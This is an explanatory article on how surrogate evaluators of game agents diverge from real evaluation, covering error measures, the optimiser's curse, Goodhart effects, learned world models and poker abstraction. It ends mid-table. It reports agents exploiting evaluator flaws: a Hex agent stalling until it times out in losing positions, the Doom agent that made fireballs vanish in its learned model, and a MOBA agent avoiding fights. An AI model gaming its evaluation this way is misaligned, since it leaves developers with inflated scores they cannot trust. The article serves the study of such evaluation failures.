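# How surrogate evaluators of game agents diverge from the real evaluation

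## What a surrogate evaluator is and how its error is measured

A surrogate evaluator is a substitute for the real test of how well a program plays a game. Developers use one when they have to score thousands of programs and the real test is too slow or too expensive to run on all of them. The substitute may be a statistical model that predicts results, a simplified version of the game, a faster copy of the game engine, or a handful of real games instead of hundreds. Its scores differ from the real ones, and how much that matters depends on which programs it scores wrongly, because developers keep the programs with the highest scores and discard the rest.

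In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Exactly one player can succeed, so there are no draws. Suppose a developer wants a Hex program for a tournament in which each player has one minute for the whole game and the referee scores an overrun as a loss. The program is the *agent*. The *full evaluation path* is everything that produces the tournament score: engine, opponents, clock, referee rules, number of games and scoring. The *optimiser* is any procedure that searches for agents with high scores, such as an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to the best agents so far, reinforcement learning, which shifts an agent towards moves that earned reward, or a language model that rewrites the agent's code.

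If a game takes two minutes, testing one candidate over 100 games takes more than three hours, and testing 10,000 candidates takes nearly four years on one machine. A *surrogate* that needs a hundredth of a second per candidate evaluates all of them in under two minutes. The surrogate might be a neural network that reads an agent's settings and predicts its win rate, or a Hex engine that lets the agent examine a fixed number of positions per move instead of using a clock.

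These figures are invented, but real ones can be just as lopsided. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for aircraft wing design, the learned surrogate scores a wing in about a second, while the recorded flow simulations average 30.4 processor-core hours. Volz's *Uncertainty Handling in Surrogate Assisted Optimisation of Games* (2019) describes a further difficulty with games. A designer who wants to know how hard a level is for people cannot easily get people to play thousands of levels, so an AI player often stands in for them. Surrogates do not always help, though. On Volz's artificial test problems, ordinary evolutionary algorithms without a surrogate frequently beat the surrogate-assisted ones, including Volz's own.

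### Where the gap comes from

An agent's surrogate score is $S$, and its real score $R$ is the average it would reach over unlimited games on the full evaluation path. The *gap* is $S - R$, so a positive gap means that the surrogate overrates the agent. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) calls this discrepancy the "proxy-quality gap" and counts the evaluator as a component of the system under study, arguing that reported gains depend on how closely the computable score follows true quality.

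One source of error is a missing or wrong rule. A Hex surrogate without a clock overrates slow agents every time it runs, so playing more games does not reduce the error. Volz points out that optimisation methods usually model error as symmetric around zero, which suits measurement noise, but a simulation that replaces the real evaluation can err mostly in one direction.

Sampling noise shrinks as an agent plays more games. An agent that wins half its games in the long run will win seven or more out of ten about one time in six. The standard error of its win rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, so it falls from about 16 percentage points after ten games to 1.6 points after a thousand.

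When an optimiser selects the highest-scoring of many candidates, that candidate's score probably contains an error in its favour, whether from rules or from noise. Selection adds no error to any single score, but the surrogate's scores can be right on average over all candidates and still be too high for the one the developer keeps.

A test harness, the code that sets up the trials and collects the results, can also produce a gap without any optimisation. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) reports an example with a simulated humanoid robot. The test reset many copies of the robot together, waited a fixed time and pushed them all. Walking is periodic, and whether a push topples the robot depends on where in its stride it lands. Because the copies were in step, the push caught them all at the same point. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88% of the robots, while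 a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. Adding robots would have made the measurement more precise without correcting the error. When Bora drew each robot's push time at random from a one-second window, the anomaly disappeared, and falls while walking, pooled over four directions, rose steadily from 3% at the weakest push to 47% at the strongest. A batch of games that all begin from the same opening position can have the same fault.

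### Measures of the gap

Suppose the developer runs the full evaluation once on $n$ agents to check the surrogate. Each agent then has a gap $g_i = S_i - R_i$. Different ways of summarising these gaps can lead to quite different conclusions about the same surrogate.

The *mean gap* is the plain average of the $g_i$. It shows whether the surrogate overrates agents on average, but opposite errors cancel. A surrogate that overrates half the agents by 20 points and underrates the other half by 20 has a mean gap of zero.

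Squaring the gaps before averaging them, and taking the root afterwards, prevents the cancelling:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^2}$$

The square of this *root-mean-square error* equals the squared mean gap plus the variance of the gaps. A surrogate that overrates every agent by exactly 10 points therefore has an error of 10, even though it ranks the agents perfectly and a developer who only wants the best one would still pick the right agent. Squaring also gives a few large misses great weight. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that one benchmark for estimating agents' performance from recorded data uses the absolute error instead, to make the measure more robust to outliers. That robustness is a drawback when an optimiser uses the surrogate to search for agents, because the outliers may be exactly the agents it finds.

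When a surrogate is used to choose between agents, putting them in the right order matters more than predicting their exact scores. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues this for treatment policies in healthcare and leaves out squared error. *Rank correlation* measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical through 0 for unrelated to −1 for reversed. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine et al., 2020) defines Spearman's version as the ordinary correlation between the agents' ranks on the two scores.

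Rank correlation weights every position in the ranking equally, but an optimiser uses only the top. If a surrogate ranks the worst of 100 agents first and the other 99 behind it in their correct order, Spearman's correlation with the true ranking is 0.94, which most people would call excellent, yet the optimiser picks the worst agent.

Two further measures look at the choice itself. The *selection gap* is the gap of the chosen agent $k$, the one with the highest surrogate score: $S_k - R_k$. It tells the developer how far the advertised score will disappoint. *Regret* is the real score lost by trusting the surrogate's choice, that is, the best real score among the candidates minus $R_k$. The two can come apart completely. If the surrogate overrates the truly best agent by 30 points and still ranks it first, the selection gap is 30 and the regret is zero. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised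 experiments, puts the point in general terms: regret depends only on which option one picks and not on the estimate attached to it. A simple identity links the two,

$$S_k - R_k = \left(S_k - \max_i R_i\right) + \text{regret},$$

so the disappointment consists of a promise beyond the best agent available plus the cost of not having taken that agent.

Computing regret requires the real score of every candidate, and the surrogate was meant to avoid running all those evaluations. Regret can also be zero when every candidate is poor. Developers often send the surrogate's top few candidates to the full evaluation instead of relying on a single winner. For that procedure, Paine and colleagues use regret@k, the difference between the best real score in the whole set and the best real score among the surrogate's top $k$.

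All of these measures represent an agent by a single number. But a surrogate's errors vary between positions within a game. The *on-policy error* measures them in the positions that the optimised agent reaches through its own play.

### Outcome channels

A game can end in more ways than a win or a loss. An *outcome channel* is one distinct way in which a game can end or be scored: a win, a draw, a time-out, an illegal move, a crash, a move limit. If agent $a$ ends a game in channel $c$ with probability $p_c(a)$, and the rules give that channel the value $v_c$, the real score is

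$$R(a) = \sum_c p_c(a)\, v_c .$$

A surrogate can get a probability wrong, or a value, or it can lack a channel entirely.

Back to Hex. A win is worth 1, a loss 0 and an overrun of the clock 0, and the opponents never overrun. The developer builds the surrogate from game records, but the script that reads the records keeps only games in which one side completed its connection. Timed-out games drop out, and the surrogate's score is the share of wins among the rest. Two agents play 100 real games each:

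| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 55 | 60 |
| Losses | 25 | 38 |
| Time-outs | 20 | 2 |
| Real win rate | 55% | 60% |
| Surrogate score | 55/80 = 68.8% | 60/98 = 61.2% |
| Gap | +13.8 points | +1.2 points |

The surrogate prefers A, while B wins more games. The mean gap is 7.5 points, the root-mean-square error 9.8, the rank correlation −1, the selection gap 13.8 and the regret 5. (The example takes the counts as exact rates. In practice the standard error of the difference between two such agents after 100 games each is about seven points, so this result alone would not establish that B is better.)

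Leaving a channel out looks neutral, but it amounts to giving the channel a value. Let $m$ be the average value of the games that remain. Dividing by the remaining games has the same effect as scoring each dropped game at $m$, so with a time-out probability $p_T$ and a true time-out value $v_T$ the gap is

$$S - R = p_T\,(m - v_T).$$

For A that is 0.20 × 0.688, or 13.8 points, and for B it is 0.02 × 0.612, or 1.2. If every agent timed out equally often, the omission would not change the order, because a time-out is worth nothing and ignoring time-outs would raise every score by the same factor. If the tournament instead gave half a point for a time-out, A would be ahead, 65% to 61%. A moves ahead of B once a time-out is worth more than about 0.28 of a win. A surrogate can therefore be adequate under one set of referee rules and misleading under another, even when the same agents play the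 same moves.

An optimiser can increase the surrogate's error. If it changes A to stop moving whenever A is about to lose, A now has 55 wins, no losses and 45 time-outs. Its real score is still 55%, but its surrogate score is 100%.

WingBench has a counterpart to the missing channel. Its simulation can fail to score a wing, either because the software cannot build a valid mesh around the shape or because the flow calculation does not finish. This happened for 4,009 of the 6,629 requests in the study. The surrogate was trained only on simulations that converged, and it often predicted strong scores in regions where the simulation was unreliable. Yang and colleagues report the share of recommended designs that receive a valid score and, separately, the average quality of those designs, rather than assigning a value to failures. They had no natural value to assign, because a failed run reflects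 a problem in the simulation pipeline and does not prove that the wing could not fly. In a tournament, the referee's rules determine how a failure is scored, so a surrogate should include that score.

### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call the part of the gap that comes from selection the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average).

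The proof is short, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in a few lines. Let $k$ be the candidate with the highest surrogate score and $m$ the one that is truly best. Then $S_k \ge S_m$, because $k$ came first, and $R_k \le R_m$, because nothing is better than $m$. Together these give

$$S_k - R_k \;\ge\; S_m - R_m .$$

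The surrogate's scores do not affect which candidate is $m$, so the right-hand side averages zero when the scores are unbiased. The average selection gap cannot be negative, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that it is zero only if the surrogate is certain to pick the best candidate.

In Smith and Winkler's first example, all options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Equal true values are the worst case because the choice then depends only on the errors. When the true values differ, the best option is chosen more often and the expected disappointment is smaller. The article's figures for this effect were wrong because of a simulation error. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007, but Ben-Haim's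 notes still reproduce the old figures. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the corrected figures are a 73% chance of choosing the best option and an expected disappointment of 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the article. With a spacing of two standard deviations, they are 92% and 0.21.

Errors that all the candidates share do less harm. If a surrogate overrates every agent by the same unknown amount, the error doesn't change which agent wins. Positive correlation between the agents' errors reduces the part of the disappointment that selection causes, and negative correlation increases it.

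For game agents a more useful model lets true quality vary. Let

$$S = Q + E,$$

where $Q$ is an agent's true quality, measured from the average of the pool, and $E$ is an error independent of it. Both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the optimiser screens 100 candidates. Variances of independent quantities add, so $S$ has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, a value that follows by numerical integration from the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The winner's expected surrogate score is therefore 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55.

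How much of that is quality? $Q$ and $E$ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each supplies half of any given total. The winner's expected true quality is about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error. For unequal spreads the general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\; s .$$

If the errors vary twice as much as the qualities in variance, only a third of the winner's score is real.

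In this pool the mean gap is zero and the root-mean-square error is 1, and neither figure changes with the number of candidates. The selection gap does change. The number of candidates screened is one measure of *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard the optimiser searches against the surrogate, and the same calculation for other numbers gives:

| Candidates screened | Surrogate score of the winner | True quality of the winner | Regret |
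|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.13 |

The selection gap equals the true quality in every row, because each is half of the score. The gap, regret and true quality all grow with more search. Under these assumptions, a developer who screens 10,000 candidates ends up with a better one than a developer who screens 100, but overestimates its quality by more. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, also stresses that the decision is not a bad one, but the naive estimate of its value is wrong.

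A developer can correct the estimate in two ways. The first is to shrink it by the fraction in the formula above, which is essentially the Bayesian remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed. This works well only if the developer has a good estimate of the spread of true quality. The second is to score the winner again on games that played no part in choosing it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that this second, independent estimate is unbiased, regardless of any bias in the first. A *held-out evaluation* applies this idea with games, opponents or random seeds that neither the optimiser nor the surrogate has used.

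*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect outside games, on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The loops reused the same items in every generation, so the formula for a single choice does not account for all of this inflation. Checking on 64 fresh items removed the average bias from the reported gains, though a single check could still be off by about 6 points.

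### When more search makes the agent worse

The steady rise in the table depends on the assumptions about error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens as the score a candidate must reach rises without limit. If the error is independent of quality and light-tailed, so that very large errors are extremely rare, expected true quality keeps rising as long as the pool contains better candidates. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality falls back to the average of the unselected pool. A very high score then almost always comes from one very large error and carries hardly any information about the agent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) found that Goodhart's law has only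 a very weak effect when errors are normal, but that the score and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers when errors follow a power law.

Heavy tails are not the only route to a fall. Errors may also depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues concede that the independence they assume seems not to hold in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. If quality has variance $a$, error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then among normal candidates with scores above a high threshold $t$ the expected quality is close to

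$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; t .$$

They prove this for $a > b$, where the fraction is always positive and search keeps helping. The same fraction is the slope of quality on score for any pair of normal variables, but it can turn negative when the errors vary more than the qualities do. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$ it is −0.25, so agents with higher scores are worse on average. In a game this would mean that the habits that inflate an agent's surrogate score also lose real games, and that agents differ more in how much their scores are inflated than in how well they play. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors go together with low quality, and expected quality falls towards the lowest possible value.

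Most game scores are bounded (a win rate cannot exceed 100%), so they have no tails in the strict sense. The practical equivalent is a rare kind of agent with a very large error, such as the Hex player that lets its clock run out in every lost position. Suppose that in the model above, one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw in the surrogate and scores 10, although its true quality is only average, 0. A search over 100 candidates will probably not include such an agent, and the winner's expected quality is 1.60 instead of 1.77. With 1,000 candidates, the chance of including at least one is 63%, and expected quality falls to 0.84. With 10,000, expected quality is practically zero. An optimiser that learns from its earlier scores, instead of drawing candidates at random, would reach that point sooner, since it can build on candidates that exploit the flaw slightly. Over the whole pool,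 adding these agents raises the mean gap only from 0 to 0.01 and the root-mean-square error from 1.00 to 1.05.

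## A Doom agent trained inside a learned copy of the game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for the shooter game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game, and put it in the real game only after training. In early experiments, the agent found a way to survive in the copy, but the same strategy did not work in the real game.

### The learned game

The scenario, Take Cover, runs in VizDoom, a version of Doom for AI research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent can move left, move right or stay put. Its score is the number of time steps it survives. A game ends only when the agent dies or reaches the limit of 2,100 steps, about a minute. An agent solves the scenario if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive games.

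Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of an agent that moved at random. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They trained a second, recurrent network to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the agent's action and a memory of the game so far. The recurrent network also outputs the probability that the agent dies in the next frame. When it runs on its own predictions, it generates whole games without the Doom engine. Researchers call such a network a *world model* and the games it generates *imagined*.

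The agent chooses its move from one weighted sum of 1,088 inputs. The optimiser was CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws sets of weights from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets that scored best. Each generation had 64 agents, and each agent played 16 games in the learned copy.

The imagined game ends only if the predicted probability of death exceeds 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this cutoff more stable than ending the game at random with the predicted probability. With the cutoff, however, an agent with a predicted 40% chance of dying at every step never dies in the imagined game, while under random endings it would last two or three steps on average.

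### How the agent got rid of the fireballs

In some imagined games, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear.

The Doom engine stores a fireball as an object that keeps flying whatever the player does. In the surrogate, a fireball is only a pattern in the compressed frame and the memory, and the network has to predict it anew at every step. The network was trained on recordings of random play, so an agent that moves in an unusual, systematic way can reach combinations of frame and memory that never occurred in training. If the network then leaves the fireball out of one prediction, the next prediction starts from a frame without a fireball. With no fireballs, the predicted probability of death stays low and the game continues towards 2,100 steps. CMA-ES keeps the weights that produced the longest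 games, regardless of why the games were long.

The agent's inputs made the exploit easier to find. Of the 1,088 inputs, 64 describe the current frame and the other 1,024 are the recurrent network's memory, which the network uses to generate the next frame. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. The optimiser could tie the agent's moves directly to the variables that determine whether a fireball appears, whereas an agent that saw only the screen would have had to infer them. In the real game the agent still receives this memory, updated from real frames, but the memory doesn't affect the monsters.

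### Temperature

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the surrogate more random. The recurrent network assigns probabilities to several possible continuations, and a *temperature* $\tau$ controls how the surrogate samples from them. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the network gives a 10% chance to a continuation in which a monster fires, that chance stays at 10% at $\tau = 1$, drops to 1.2% at 0.5 and about 3 in 10 billion at 0.1, and rises to 12.9% at 1.15. A higher temperature also adds noise within each continuation. Fireballs then fly less predictably, and a trick that depends on an exact sequence of frames works less often.

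Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games. The ± figures are standard deviations over games:

| Temperature | Surrogate score | Real score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
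| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |

At 0.10 the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. A mean of 2,086 with a standard deviation of 140 is what results if 99 games in 100 reach the limit and one ends around step 700. This is a different failure from the vanishing fireballs. Almost every agent gets a perfect score, so the optimiser has nothing to select on, and the agent it returns plays about as well as a random one. (Ha and Schmidhuber write that it does worse than random, but the difference of 17 steps is only about 1.4 standard errors.)

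The agent that performed best in the real game was trained at temperature 1.15. The imagined game was harder than Doom at that setting, and the agent survived 174 steps longer in the real one. It also beat the best score on the public leaderboard at the time, 820. A developer who chose the temperature with the smallest gap between surrogate and real scores would have picked 1.30, whose agent survived 339 fewer steps in the real game than the best agent. Going by the highest surrogate score, the developer would have picked 0.10, whose agent survived 899 fewer. Across the five agents, the rank correlation between surrogate and real scores is −0.7, though each surrogate score comes from a different version of the surrogate.

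Ha and Schmidhuber could not have identified 1.15 as the best temperature from the surrogate alone. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the paper, describes the temperature as a trade-off between realism and exploitability, and they used real games to find the best setting. The standard error of each real score is a tenth of its standard deviation, so the lead of 1.15 over 1.00 is about three standard errors. These standard errors account for chance variation between games but not between training runs, since the table has one agent per temperature. The paper also reports the winning score of 1,092 as its headline result, without a separate held-out evaluation, so that score is probably a little too high.

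### Endings that go missing

Training in imagination has since spread to larger games. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced *Dreamer 4*, which improves a Minecraft agent purely inside a learned video model. Predicting episode endings remains a weak point.

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), a study of Atari games, used separate networks to predict rewards and endings, and selected both for precision, so that few of their positive predictions would be false. This makes sense for rewards, because an agent can exploit a reward that does not exist. It also keeps imagined games from stopping too early, but the network that predicts endings may then miss more of the real ones. Missing an ending is more dangerous than predicting a false one in a game like Take Cover, where every extra step earns a point.

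The scoring rule can also lose an ending that the model predicts correctly. In an experiment in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), 99.7% of imagined episodes ended within the 15 steps that the model generated, and the model was good at recognising endings. A naive score nevertheless went on counting imagined reward after the end. The corrected score weights the reward at step $t$ by the probability that the episode has got that far,

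$$p_t = \prod_{k<t} c_k ,$$

where $c_k$ is the predicted probability that the episode continues at step $k$.

### The same problem in a ten-hero game

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) trained an agent inside a learned copy of a much larger game, in which two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes and try to destroy each other's base. The agent controlled one team, and the program that ships with the game controlled the other. Imagined episodes lasted 1,400 steps. Most comparable systems limit the optimiser to 15 to 20 imagined steps at a time because errors compound over an episode. The simulation lemma, introduced below with fitted opponents, bounds this effect.

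In the early runs, the agent improved to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six training updates. The imagined reward did not predict the drop. Over one such collapse, its correlation with real wins was 0.23, and no other quantity that Kieto tracked in training had a correlation stronger than 0.37, positive or negative. Kills and deaths in the real games correlated closely with real wins, at 0.84 and 0.82. The agent was learning to avoid fights, because the reward penalised deaths and the model gave too much reward for safely collecting experience points. Real games then ran to the time limit, which Kieto's evaluation does not count as a win.

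The model's errors depended on who was playing. On the kind of games it was trained on, it predicted about the right number of falling towers, which earn the attacking side a reward. On the final agent's own games, it predicted 1.79 times the actual number. Retraining the model on the agent's latest real games reduced this on-policy error, bringing the ratio down to 1.16. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes the same pattern in robotics, where a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed agent visits. Kieto also compared further training in the old and retrained models, starting both times from the same agent, which won 53% of its games. Its win rate fell to 49.0% with the old model and rose to 58.2% with the retrained one.

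Even the retrained model produced only 0.42 times as many hero deaths as the real game. In real games the agent overreached, dying 3.3 times for every kill. Kieto presents the link between the model's missing deaths and the agent's overreaching as an inference still to be tested, for instance by correcting the number of deaths in the model and seeing whether the agent becomes more careful.

With retraining, no penalty for deaths, and a constraint that kept it close to its best version so far, the agent won 70.2% of 600 held-out games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, where the shipped program also wins none when it plays itself. Although the agent trained only in the model, the project used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the agent. Choosing this way also inflated scores. The version that looked best before the retraining loop won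 45% of the games used for selection and 34% of the held-out games.

### Scoring agents that do not adapt

Robotics researchers also use world models to compare finished agents, which saves trials on real robots. These agents were not optimised against the world model, so it is easier to rank them correctly, and the rankings are often good. *WoVR+* (2026) compared two agents on three tasks, with 120 imagined and 120 real trials per agent-task pair, and found a rank correlation of 0.94. With six pairs, this means that the two rankings differed only by a swap of two adjacent pairs. Because the correlation was calculated across tasks as well as agents, differences in task difficulty could account for much of it.

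Learned models can overrate or underrate agents. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were on the real robot, while *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that pretrained models tended to underrate agents. *DreamTrue* (2026) shows that the error can also depend on how good the agent is. Its baseline models sometimes showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. A line fitted to their predictions gives a success rate of 8.7% for an agent that never succeeds and almost exactly 100% for one that always does. This kind of error favours weak agents, which narrows the differences between agents. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator.

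Rankings can be less accurate when the model's errors feed back into behaviour. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) compared four ways of testing systems that estimate a robot's state. In one, each error in the predicted state changed the next control command, which changed the following prediction. This test seems closest to real operation, but it had the lowest rank correlation with real control performance (0.743) and the largest regret.

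### Using imagined episodes only to set the order

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the surrogate a more limited role. The system looks for situations in which a trained agent fails, such as a road on which a self-driving car leaves the track. The agent stays fixed while the optimiser searches over test configurations. A world model learned from the agent's training log generates several episodes for each configuration, and the scores determine which configurations are run in the simulator. A failure counts only if it occurs in the simulator.

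DreamTest does not use a 50% cutoff for endings. If $d_t$ is the predicted probability that the episode ends at step $t$, given that it is still running, and $y_t$ the predicted probability that such an ending is a failure, the score of one imagined episode is

$$s = \sum_t \Big[\prod_{k<t}(1-d_k)\Big]\, d_t\, y_t ,$$

and DreamTest averages this over the episodes. A 10% chance of a crash therefore adds to the score instead of vanishing. Xu and colleagues tested the rule on DonkeyCar, the driving benchmark, with a measure of how well a score puts failures first. A random order would get about 0.12. The full rule reached 0.39, and using only the failure prediction at the last imagined step gave 0.15.

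The imagined episodes are far from exact. The rank correlation between imagined and real episode lengths is 0.74 for a parking task and 0.82 for DonkeyCar. For a walking humanoid it is only 0.23, but 93% of those episodes run to the time limit, so there is little variation to predict. On DonkeyCar, the model sometimes lets the car drive on after the point where the real one crashed. This pushes failure scores towards zero, but Xu and colleagues argue that the roads can still be ranked correctly. The ranking holds if the model misses crashes about equally often on all roads. If it missed them mainly on one kind of road, those roads would rank too low to be tested in the simulator. Testing only the top candidates there catches false alarms but not these missed failures.

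Each method could send 50 configurations to the simulator. With the best search procedure for each task, DreamTest found on average 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 on DonkeyCar. The best competing surrogates found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and on DonkeyCar. Most of the configurations that DreamTest predicted to fail did not produce a new failure, so its predictions would be poor as a final verdict. Using them to choose which configurations to simulate still saves many simulator runs.

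The choice of optimiser still mattered. A genetic algorithm, which mutates known failures, used the same surrogate to search for DonkeyCar roads. Of its 50 roads, 36.8 made the car fail, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of failures already in the log. Xu and colleagues suggest that the surrogate was accurate enough to keep the search near known crashes, while the noisier scores of weaker surrogates let it drift away.

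## Poker strategies solved in a simplified game

Poker is hard to solve because of its size. Programmers know the rules exactly, so they don't need to learn a model of the game from recordings, but even two-player limit Texas hold'em, the smallest game in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, has about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> states. For years the standard approach was to build a much smaller game that resembles the real one, solve it, and play the solution in the real game. The small game is the surrogate, and a strategy that nobody can beat there may still lose heavily in real hold'em.

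Each player receives two private cards, and the dealer reveals five public cards over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the better hand wins. "Limit" means the rules fix the size of every bet.

### Solving the small game

*Abstraction* puts similar hands into groups, called buckets, and a player in the abstract game must play all the hands in a bucket the same way. A common method ranks hands by expected strength, roughly their chance of winning once all the public cards are out, and divides the ranking into equal buckets. With 10 buckets per round and a player who remembers the earlier ones, the last round has 10,000 (10<sup>4</sup>) possible bucket sequences. Another design uses 9,000 buckets and a player who forgets the buckets of earlier rounds. Both abstract games have about 57 million *information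 sets*, which are decision points as seen by a player who doesn't know the opponent's cards.

When hands are grouped into buckets, neither the agent nor the opponent it trains against can respond to differences between hands in the same bucket, but a real opponent can.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) solves the abstract game through a kind of self-play. It starts with an arbitrary strategy for each player and repeats four steps:

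1. At every information set, calculate what each action would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy.
2. Subtract what the player's current mix of actions earns there. The difference is the *regret* for not having taken that action every time. CFR weights it by the probability that the cards and the opponent lead to this point, as if the player had been trying to reach it.
3. Add the regret to a running total for the action.
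4. In the next iteration, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals and ignore the negative ones.

If the totals are −20 for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for raising, the player next calls with probability 0.75, raises with probability 0.25 and does not fold. The strategies may keep changing, but their average approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. After $T$ iterations, a player's average regret is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$. Once it is below $\varepsilon$ for both players, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching from their average strategy while the other player keeps theirs.

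### Exploitability

An equilibrium of the abstract game is safe only against opponents who use the same buckets. *Exploitability* measures how much a strategy loses, relative to optimal play, against the opponent that plays best against it. If the players swap seats after every game, optimal play breaks even, and the exploitability of a strategy $\sigma$ is what its best opponent wins on average over the two seats:

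$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = \frac{b_1(\sigma_2) + b_2(\sigma_1)}{2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the strategy's play in the first and second seat, and $b_2(\sigma_1)$ is the most that a second player can win on average against $\sigma_1$. Winnings are measured in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each game. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/g on average, because they lose half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. Strong professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

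A strategy's score here is minus its exploitability. CFR drives exploitability in the abstract game towards zero, so a strategy that loses 300 mbb/g to its best opponent in the real game has a gap of nearly +300 mbb/g between its abstract and real scores.

For a long time nobody could measure this gap in limit hold'em, because finding the best opponent meant visiting every state, which would take about ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), cut the work to 76 processor-days. Their method goes through the public situations, meaning the bets and cards that both players see. In each one it looks up the evaluated strategy's probabilities once and reuses them for all of the best opponent's possible hands (up to 1,326). They also merged situations that differ only in the suits of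 the cards, and divided the calculation into 24,570 parts that could run in parallel.

### When a finer abstraction gives a worse strategy

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that using more buckets can produce worse strategies, even though it makes the abstract game more like the real one. The paper's test game, Leduc hold'em, uses a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and a single public card appears after the first round of betting. A player whose private card matches the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. The game is small enough to solve exactly, with or without abstraction.

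The table shows the exploitability of the first player's strategy in thousandths of a small bet per hand, so the figures are not comparable with mbb/g. In every grouping, the agent also sees only whether the public card is a match.

| Groups for the agent's private card | Opponent uses the same groups | Opponent unabstracted |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king together | 755.8 | 219.3 |
| Jack and queen together, king separate | 272.2 | 69.0 |
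| All three separate | 359.9 | 55.2 |

If both players use the same groups, separating the king makes the strategy much less exploitable, but then separating the jack from the queen makes it more exploitable. Adding bet sizes can also make a strategy more exploitable. In a no-limit version of Leduc, where players choose how much to bet, Waugh and colleagues started from an abstraction in which players could only bet all their chips. Adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised exploitability from 238.0 to 373.3.

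A small matrix game from the same paper shows how this happens. One player chooses a row, the other a column, and the entry is what the row player wins:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
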